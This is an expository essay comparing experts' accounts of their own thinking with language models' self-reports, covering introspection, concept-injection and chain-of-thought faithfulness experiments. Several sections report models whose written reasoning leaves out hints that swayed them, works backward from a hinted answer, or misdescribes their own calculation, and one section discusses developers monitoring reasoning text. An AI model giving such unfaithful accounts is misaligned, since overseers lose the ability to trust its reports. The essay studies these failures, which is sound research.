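Plant pathologists had diagnosed the cases the program learned from, so their diagnoses contained enough information to produce better rules than the ones they stated. Weights fitted to doctors' and stockbrokers' judgments show a similar gap, but this experiment also measured how much accuracy the stated rules lost.

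The first objection is that some of the loss may have come from turning the experts' descriptions into numbers. The researchers made a disease's main signs count for 80% of its score and its lesser signs for 20%. In their example, a plant had mildew on the upper side of its leaves. It had all the main signs of powdery mildew and half of the lesser ones, so that disease scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew grows on the underside, but location was only one of several main signs, so it still scored 0.79 and the computer offered it as an alternative. A pathologist might have ruled it out at a glance. However, the researchers tried several ways of combining the signs and kept the one that worked best.

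There may also have been mistakes in the rules or the data. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on notes by Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow who could not reproduce the scores of the experts' rules, possibly because her copy of the data differed from the original. She also found that the experts' rule for one root disease required unusually dry weather, although all ten test cases came from unusually wet weather. Someone may have reversed the condition when writing it down.

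For a leaf disease, the experts' rule and the learned rule contradicted each other about rainfall. Edwards's copy of the data supported the learned rule, but another set of cases from Michalski supported the experts. If her copy was wrong, the program could have learned the mistake and then been marked correct on test cases that contained it. But the two diseases made up only about 20 of the 340 test cases, so errors like these probably explain little of the difference.

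Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that the program started with some of the experts' knowledge. They ran their own test without this advantage. Students graded about 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, using four qualities such as teaching method, and then wrote rules to explain their grades. The researchers trained computer models on 70% of each student's grades and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.27 for the students' own rules and 0.32 for one model, a neural network, which predicted every student's grades better than that student's rules did. Judging by how much the grades varied, predicting the average grade every time would have given an error of about 1.

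The students' apparently very poor self-knowledge may partly reflect how difficult the rules were to write. Four qualities with five levels each make 625 possible lecturers, and the students wrote an average of 13 rules to cover them. Only 14 of the 39 who graded the lecturers finished the rules to their own satisfaction. The students were also not experts, and they had no chance to test and correct their rules.

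Revision can greatly improve the rules an expert states. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes an earlier version of the soybean experiment, in which rules from the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen got 83% of new cases right and rules learned by a program got more than 99%. Jacobsen then revised his rules and got 93% right, so he could state more than his first attempt suggested. He eventually adopted the program's rules for his own reference. If they were new to him, they can't have described how he had been diagnosing plants, even though they predicted the diagnoses well.

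Michie believed that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can put into words. He was also a director of a company that sold software for learning rules from examples, as he declares in *Some comments on rule induction*, written with Bratko. That article answers a critic who asked why experts who can't explain their decisions should be any better at supplying examples. The soybean result is a good answer, because a pathologist can diagnose a plant without knowing how she does it.

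Rules that experts state can also hold up well. Ben-David and Frank, in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, tested a program for rating loan applicants that engineers had built from interviews with experts at an Israeli financial institution. The program chose the correct one of ten categories for 43% of 390 applicants. The best of 36 computer models got 49%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers measured how far off each rating was, seven models did reliably better than the program. The gap in the soybean experiment is therefore probably larger than usual, especially compared with cases where experts have had time to refine their rules.

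### Inaccurate explanations

A rule can fail because the expert left something out or because she said something false, and its score on new cases doesn't show which. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) looked at accuracy more directly. Researchers with different amounts of expertise designed simulated experiments, analyzed the data, and explained what they were doing. Their explanations were largely inaccurate. Those who relied more on abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the problem or assessing the situation, made more inaccurate statements.

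This may be partly because people who did more of this thinking had more to explain, and so more chances to be wrong. But it is still a problem for the idea that experts lose track only of routine steps, because building a mental model takes deliberate thought, much like the planning that skilled golfers talk about on the green. However, the researchers in Feldon's study were explaining their thinking, which Ericsson and Simon would expect to be less accurate than simply voicing it.

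## Language models explaining an answer after giving it

Nobody can record every step of an expert's thinking and compare it with her explanation. Researchers can come closer with a language model, because they can read its activations, change them and run it again. Several groups have used these methods to check what models report about their own answers.

### Two routes to 36 plus 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the company followed one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two routes running in parallel:

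- One route estimates the size of the total. It treats the sum as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and arrives at a number somewhere near 92.
- The other route works out only the last digit. The model has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The model then combines the results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the sum again within that conversation and found the same parallel routes as before.

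Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way to add. Training text contains many descriptions of carrying. However, when the next piece of text is the answer to a sum, training rewards whatever calculation produces the right number. So the model learned the two skills separately, and nothing in this process made its explanation match its calculation.

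The model's addition resembles a compiled skill, since the answer appears without written steps. But there is no sign that the model ever carried the 1 and later stopped needing to, as a person might after years of practice. The model is more like the people who caught balls well but described their gaze wrongly. Its explanation was one that anyone who went to school could have given, and the catchers also seem to have relied on a general theory to explain what they did.

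This is only one explanation of one sum, and the tracing relies on a second, more readable network that imitates the model. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the findings hold for the model only if the imitation is faithful. The researchers checked part of the tracing on a related problem, in which the model had to work out a journal's year of publication. When they replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9," the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. But Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's calculations, even for short questions.

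### Reporting preferences learned from examples

A model can evidently misdescribe how it did a calculation, but it might describe other processes more accurately, or improve with training. *Self-Interpretability* tests this with the weights given to different attributes in a choice. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, including Adam Morris from the studies of homes and films, invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each cared about five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and a computer drew each weight at random between −100 and 100. The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, never including the weights in the examples.

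Afterwards the models chose between new options much as the deciders would have. The weights fitted to the models' choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The researchers later fine-tuned the models on accurate reports about half of the deciders and tested them on the other half.

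| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the same deciders | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the reports about the original deciders. A model that relied on what most people want would say that Macbeth likes high ceilings, but the random weights made him equally likely to prefer low ones. The original models could rely only on common sense, and they did little or no better than chance. Unlike the models that judged swapped answers, the trained models couldn't look back at their choices to work out the weights, because the choices were not in the conversation.

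The reports could still come from a stored fact. Training on Macbeth's choices may have had two separate effects, making the model choose small condos for him and making it say that he likes them. The reports would then be accurate even if they didn't draw on the calculation behind any particular choice. Similarly, the cook may know that she adds less salt to ham soups without noticing herself do it today. Plunkett and colleagues don't rule this out.

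For the last two rows of the table, the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. Training on reports helped here too, which matters because developers mostly want to know about preferences they didn't train in. But the models' ideas about Valjean's tastes presumably come from common sense, so another model might have guessed the weights just as well. The experiment did not include one for comparison.

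The article compares the trained models' accuracy to the average correlation of 0.80 that Morris and his colleagues found in people choosing homes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figures pool the attributes of many deciders.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well a second model predicts it. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount." A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u," without writing out any reasoning. They first trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. They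 then tested both on tasks that had not appeared in the training.

| Whose behavior | Correct predictions by the model itself | Correct predictions by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the difference can't simply be due to one of them being more capable. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on answers from a Claude model. On questions where GPT-4o's answers changed after this training, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new ones.

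This is evidence of privileged access, but probably not to reasons. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out what it would write, here "Fuji," and then picks out the second letter. A person can similarly predict what she would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu, without knowing why she likes the fish. This mechanism would also explain why the models failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the name of a story's main character. Llama also lost its advantage when predicting whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" It was correct 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was correct 76.5% of the time.

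Even the advantage on short answers may have another explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model is most similar to itself, and they found that models predict themselves no better than that similarity would lead one to expect.

### Planting a concept in the activations

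In experiments first published in 2025, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread," Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added one of these patterns to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

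With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. To succeed, it had to identify the injected thought correctly and report the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey found that injections didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that adding a pattern doesn't simply make a model more likely to say yes.

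Failures were much more common. After Lindsey injected "ocean," the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Successful answers often included further details, such as how intense the thought felt. Lindsey could not verify these details and suspects the model may have made them up.

Another experiment resembles choice blindness. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread," as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, the model was more likely to claim the word as its own. Adding the pattern only after the reply did not have this effect.

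So the model's answer depended partly on a real internal state, its earlier activations, and not only on the words in the conversation. But when it claimed the word as its own, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, when the real reason was that Lindsey had put it there.

### Objections to the injection experiments

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such experiments don't yet show introspection. They set two conditions:

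- Privileged access: the input alone must not be enough to produce the report.
- Second-order computation: the report must come from a representation about an internal state, such as "something has changed my normal state," and not just from the ordinary effects of that state.

The second condition is harder to test. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. It might detect many injections, but few people would say it was monitoring itself. Lindsey sets a similar requirement and acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the models meet it.

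Singh and colleagues first show how an experiment can fail to establish privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups by the activations each sentence produced in a model. After seeing some examples, the model could sort new sentences fairly well, which seemed to require access to its activations. But a simple classifier that received only the model's initial codes for the words did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues instead based the groups on a feature of the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group. The model could have done the original task without access to its activations, though these results don't prove that it has none.

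The injection experiments meet the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injected concept. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had otherwise reproduced Lindsey's results, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

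These models seem to detect that something is unusual, but not that someone has changed their activations. The result is weaker evidence about Claude, because only Anthropic has the access needed to repeat the test on the model Lindsey used. Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could monitor its own states without identifying where they came from, just as a person can notice a tune in her head without knowing where she heard it.

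*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how a model detects an injected concept. It reports that some late steps in the model's calculation favor the answer "No" by default, and that an injected concept triggers earlier steps that suppress them. The paper concludes that this is more than a general push toward "Yes," but it still describes the process as detecting anomalies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether detecting an anomaly in one's own activations counts as introspection.

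Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that a concept had been injected, even though its intermediate activations contained clear signs of the injection. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, and false alarms increased by only 0.6%. It was still poor at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, recovering 1.05 bits of information out of the roughly 3.2 needed to always choose correctly.

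### Putting activations into words

Researchers can also try to translate activations into English without asking the model for a report. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two adapted copies of the model. The first turns a pattern of activations into a few English phrases, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from those phrases. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. In tests on three Claude models, the rebuilt patterns captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

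In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that successful rebuilding shows only that the phrases identify the pattern, not that they explain what it does. They imagine a description with two parts: the pattern occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first part. If someone replaced the claim about softening bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new words happened to point to a different pattern.

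To find out what a pattern inside a model does, researchers have to change it and see what happens. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it seemed to represent Texas internally before answering "Austin." They replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the answer became "Sacramento." If the model had memorized the answer without using Texas as a step, the replacement should not have had this effect.

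The tool's developers have made similar checks. In one, a Claude model was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the tool's description suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit." The developers changed the description to "mouse," rebuilt the pattern, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that "rabbit" had identified a state that affected the line, but point out that the evidence for this was the change in the model's output, not the rebuilding score.

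Their argument is sound, though it doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong. The argument matters most when no other check is available, as with a description of the model as believing it is in a test. The tool's developers recommend looking for themes that recur across descriptions and confirming them by other methods.

### Running the model again without the suspected cause

A researcher can remove one fact from a language model's prompt and run the model again. This is very similar to having the cook salt the same soup in the same state of mind but without knowing about the ham, which the cook can't do.

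Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this to measure the influence of race and gender. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers varied the person's race and gender and also ran a version that mentioned neither. They then compared the odds of a yes, meaning the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

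change = ln(odds with race and gender) − ln(odds without them)

The change in log-odds averaged 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, ignoring direction. Changes of these sizes multiply or divide the odds by about 3.8 and 47, respectively. Even the larger change may leave the answer the same if the model was already almost certain. But the researchers can measure the change for a single decision, which is impossible with a person.

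Christian and Mazor also asked the models to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the person's race and gender. This moved the answers even further from the ones the models gave when the information was missing, raising the average gap to 5.46 for Qwen and 9.24 for GPT-4.1. The models were therefore poor at working out how they would have answered otherwise, and naming a cause partly means making a claim about that. The researchers then let the models question a fresh copy of themselves. Given the same instruction, GPT-4.1 used this option 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

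Rerunning a model with a fact removed has limits too. It can test only the causes someone thinks to remove, and it shows that a fact mattered but not how. Removing a fact can also change the wording. Christian and Mazor, for example, replaced "he" and "she" with "they," so part of the gap may come from the new wording.

Reruns can also show whether the model had anything to report. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which a model is told to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10, reply "DONE," and reveal the number later. If a researcher repeats only the last step from exactly the same state, and the model answers 7 once and 3 the next time, it can't have settled on either number before the question. Similarly, asking a model why it gave an answer starts a new calculation, which may produce a reason that played no part in the original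 answer. But Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests that the new calculation can sometimes draw on the earlier activations.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and it is hard to predict how their successors would do. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, were also the best at detecting injections. But capability made little difference among the other models, and models that had received only the first stage of training did no better than chance. Fine-tuning may therefore matter as much as capability.

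In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested several newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 63%. DeepSeek V4 got 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing, yet it reported the highest average confidence, 88%. After learning the correct ages, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations.

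Lee concludes, correctly, that a model can diagnose its mistakes fluently without judging any better, but the diagnosis can still be right. DeepSeek V4 may well have assumed that formal writing comes from adults, and it had no chance to learn from its explanations because each session started afresh. The study used only three short texts, but it suggests a better test. Claude Fable 5 became less accurate when the prompt said that the texts came from a community-college biology exam. A researcher could ask the model whether that information had affected its matches, then compare its reply with the matches it makes without the information.

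## Written reasoning in language models compared with thinking aloud

Most of the models in those experiments had to explain answers they had already given. Many models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. This looks much more like a think-aloud report, because it often contains intermediate results and is written before anyone has asked for a reason. People's reports are usually more accurate under these conditions, but a model's written reasoning serves a different purpose.

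### Working notes

A language model's written reasoning is part of its calculation, because the model computes each new piece of text from everything before it. Thinking aloud, by contrast, is supposed to leave a person's thinking unchanged. The model's reasoning is more like the sums the cook scribbles on an order slip than like her muttering over the pot. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, similarly finds it more helpful to think of the text as a scratchpad for problems that need memory or planning than as a story about how the model reasoned.

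Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that writing out the reasoning raised a model's accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%. In a think-aloud study, this change would be a serious case of reactivity, but improving accuracy is the purpose of having a model write out its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may still leave things out, because its later calculations can draw on the activations it computed for earlier words as well as on the words themselves. Models learn to write reasoning from human explanations, other models' reasoning and rewards for correct answers, none of which requires the text to match the activations. A model may therefore write several paragraphs of reasoning even when its activations already favor one answer.

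### Three questions about the text

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Suppose the trainee asks a model what the lentils for fifteen people will cost. The recipe uses 240 grams for six people, and lentils cost $4 a kilogram. The model writes "240 ÷ 6 = 40. 40 × 15 = 600. That costs $2.40," and answers $2.40.

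- Sufficiency: does the text determine the answer? It does here, because anyone who saw only these sums would also answer $2.40. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is how uncertain someone who knows the reasoning, C, would still be about the answer, A.
- Necessity: does the model need the text? A researcher can change the 40 to 50 and let the model continue. If it relies on the text, it should get 750 grams and answer $3.00. If it still answers $2.40, it got the answer some other way or corrected the mistake.
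- Completeness: does the text mention everything that mattered? Suppose the question also says that the chef guessed $3.00, and the model now answers $3.00. If its reasoning doesn't mention the guess, it has left out something that changed the answer. Jia and colleagues' formal version is I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt, P, reveals nothing more about the answer to someone who already knows the reasoning.

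A text can have one of these properties without the others. The lentil sums determine the answer whether or not the model needed them, and a model could need its sums but also follow a hint that doesn't appear in them.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence on whether written reasoning is complete comes from experiments that plant hints in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning argued for the option they picked and never mentioned its position.

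In 2025 Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint in questions for language models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Similarly, most people in Maier's experiment didn't mention the moving cord that had helped them. The cases are only analogous, because some of those people may never have noticed the cord, whereas the hint was in the text the models were processing.

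In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints toward a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if adding it changed the answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times. Another model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
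|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Labels attached to the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the 2025 experiment. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and partly to differences in scoring. Scoring the same answers a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. These figures depend too much on the test to describe how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

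A cruder keyword search found a larger gap, with the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final replies. A user who reads only the replies would therefore miss most of the mentions of the hint in the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing hint may make the reasoning incomplete without making it inaccurate. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention the hint, and attached it to the same question with the hint removed. They then calculated how much the text alone raised the probability of the hinted answer:

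effect through the text = P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, ordinary reasoning)

With the professor's opinion as the hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had evidently changed the arguments in the text, and the arguments then changed the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could happen. A model makes many choices as it reasons, and a hint can bias them while each step still sounds plausible. Such reasoning could satisfy Jia and colleagues' formula for completeness, because the hint affects the answer through the text, even though a reader would not know that there had been a hint.

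Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the rest of the text false. But someone who wants to know why the model chose an answer needs to know about the professor. They also found that sampling more responses can help. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts hardly helped those small models when the hints were less conspicuous, and most users read only one response.

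Whether written reasoning mentions a hint does not reliably show whether that reasoning influenced the model's answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked models' confidence in their final answers after each reasoning step. In some models, reasoning that never mentioned the hint steadily raised confidence in the hinted answer. In others, confidence stayed high from the start, even when the reasoning mentioned the hint.

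*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild (2025)* looked for similar problems using ordinary prompts rather than artificial planted hints, and found them, though at relatively low rates.

### Answers settled before the text ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, to find out when the model settles on it. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict the final answer from the model's activations. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they used another model to check whether the unfinished text had indicated an answer yet.

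One question asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe gave its eventual answer a probability above 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

The other question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model wrote through the options. At step 38, the model began to discuss the differences between the two versions and corrected the answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Someone reading the text could therefore have seen when the model changed its answer, whereas in the first case they would have thought the model was undecided when it had already settled on an answer.

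The same contrast appeared across many questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, and the reader of the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its written reasoning on hard questions also lagged behind its activations.

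"Theater" is a loaded word for text a model writes after its activations already favor an answer. Training mainly rewards correct answers, so it does little to discourage this extra text, and going through the options again might catch a mistake. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions, passages in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realized something made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. A passage beginning "wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although these passages didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

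Lanham and colleagues found a similar split in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On the algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

### Errors inserted into the reasoning

The error in the lentil sums illustrates a more direct test of necessity. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. They then measured how often its final answer was wrong.

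| Questions | Gemma's accuracy without inserted errors | Wrong after an inserted error: Gemma | Llama | Distilled DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The lentil problem is about as hard as the school math problems, so Gemma would probably still answer $2.40 after someone changed the 40 to 50. Some problems have several steps that a model doesn't need to write down. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in longer arithmetic problems, Gemma's error rate rose to 64.5%. The effect of changing a number seems to depend on how hard the problem is for that model.

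The increase from easy to hard questions may be smaller than the table suggests. When two people checked a random sample of Gemma's responses by hand, they found that it had followed the error in 24% of the harder reasoning tasks, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for school math, so the order stayed the same. The distilled DeepSeek model, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning, shows that training matters as well as difficulty. It often recovered from the errors, sometimes by pointing them out, but correcting an error in its written reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored that reasoning.

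All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much larger models may need written steps only for much harder problems. The researchers also introduced the errors themselves. A model might respond differently to its own mistake, since whatever caused the mistake could still be in its activations.

### How much needed reasoning can tell a reader

These results support a fairly strong argument for reading a model's reasoning. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve in its activations alone, the intermediate results have to pass through the text, where anyone can see them. Hard problems suit think-aloud studies for a similar reason. Arav Dhoot tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but followed hints requiring calculation hardly more often than the baseline rate. METR argues that developers who monitor models only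 need the text to contain enough to reveal what they are looking for, and its experiments suggest that the text might contain enough.

The argument is strongest for plans that take many steps. A model that can't plan a complicated fraud without notes would have trouble keeping the fraud out of those notes. The argument is weaker for biases, because a preference for one option can affect every choice without any extra calculation.

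But even a text full of calculations can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. When researchers traced the activations, they found that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would produce the hinted answer. The written steps follow the order of a normal solution, so readers can't tell from them that the model started with the answer. A think-aloud report shouldn't have this fault, since people are supposed to voice their thoughts in the order they occur.

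It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that there might be an error in the setup, and later that there might be one in a point's coordinates. The first remark didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

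Other models that read the reasoning were poor at picking out such steps. Training them for the task helped, especially when the final answer was wrong. In those cases they then did about half as well as measurement noise allowed, compared with only 10% to 20% as well when the answer was right. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no effect by their measure, because the model would have produced something equivalent whenever they restarted it. So their results show that readers can't easily find the turning points in a solution, not that most steps are useless.

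Arguments for and against using a model's written reasoning as evidence mostly address different questions. When a model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, the text is good evidence of which intermediate results it used. It is much weaker evidence of why the model took that approach, which people also tend to get wrong when they report on their own thinking.

### When training removes steps from the text

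A model may need its notes at one stage of training and not at a later one. Developers can also remove the notes deliberately. They first train a model on worked solutions, then delete a step from each solution and train it again, and so on until only the answer is left. For the lentil problem, the training text might change like this:

1. "240 ÷ 6 = 40. 40 × 15 = 600. $2.40."
2. "40 × 15 = 600. $2.40."
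3. "600. $2.40."
4. "$2.40."

At each stage, training rewards the model for getting the next number right without the missing step, so its activations have to compensate for the step's absence. They may carry out the same step, use a different method or rely on memorized answers, and the final text, "$2.40," doesn't show which. If asked for the steps, the model can write them out because it has seen many such sums, but this would be an explanation after the fact, like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

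Ordinary training can also make reasoning less complete, even when nobody deletes anything from it. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. The model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned the guess in its reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a larger model on math problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. As training went on, the model more often followed these hints without mentioning them.

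Jia and colleagues partly prevented this by letting only the reasoning text directly change the model during training. In the experiment without training hints, the model followed wrong hints about as often as before, but its reasoning usually continued to reflect them. Developers can therefore make an influence easier to see without weakening it.

These findings about models resemble the way practice shortens a person's report, but the evidence differs. Researchers have found that people thinking aloud stop mentioning memorized examples as they practice, and one theory is that this happens because their rules have merged. With models, researchers have measured how often the text mentions a hint and how early a probe can predict the answer. These experiments don't show that the model first carried out the written steps and later ran them as a unit, so calling the result a compiled skill is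 an analogy.

The analogy also fails in two ways. A merged rule leaves no intermediate result to report, but a model can keep one in its activations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did with Texas before answering Austin. And a practiced cook tends to say less as she works, whereas DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options three times even though its activations already contained the answer. A long report from someone thinking aloud suggests that she had many thoughts, but the length of a model's reasoning may reflect only what training rewarded.

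Researchers could test the comparison more closely in models than in people, because they can save a copy of a model at every stage of training but can't save earlier versions of a person. They could insert the same errors into each copy's reasoning and check its activations for intermediate results missing from the text. If the activations still contained these results after the written steps had disappeared, the model would have more to report than it had written.
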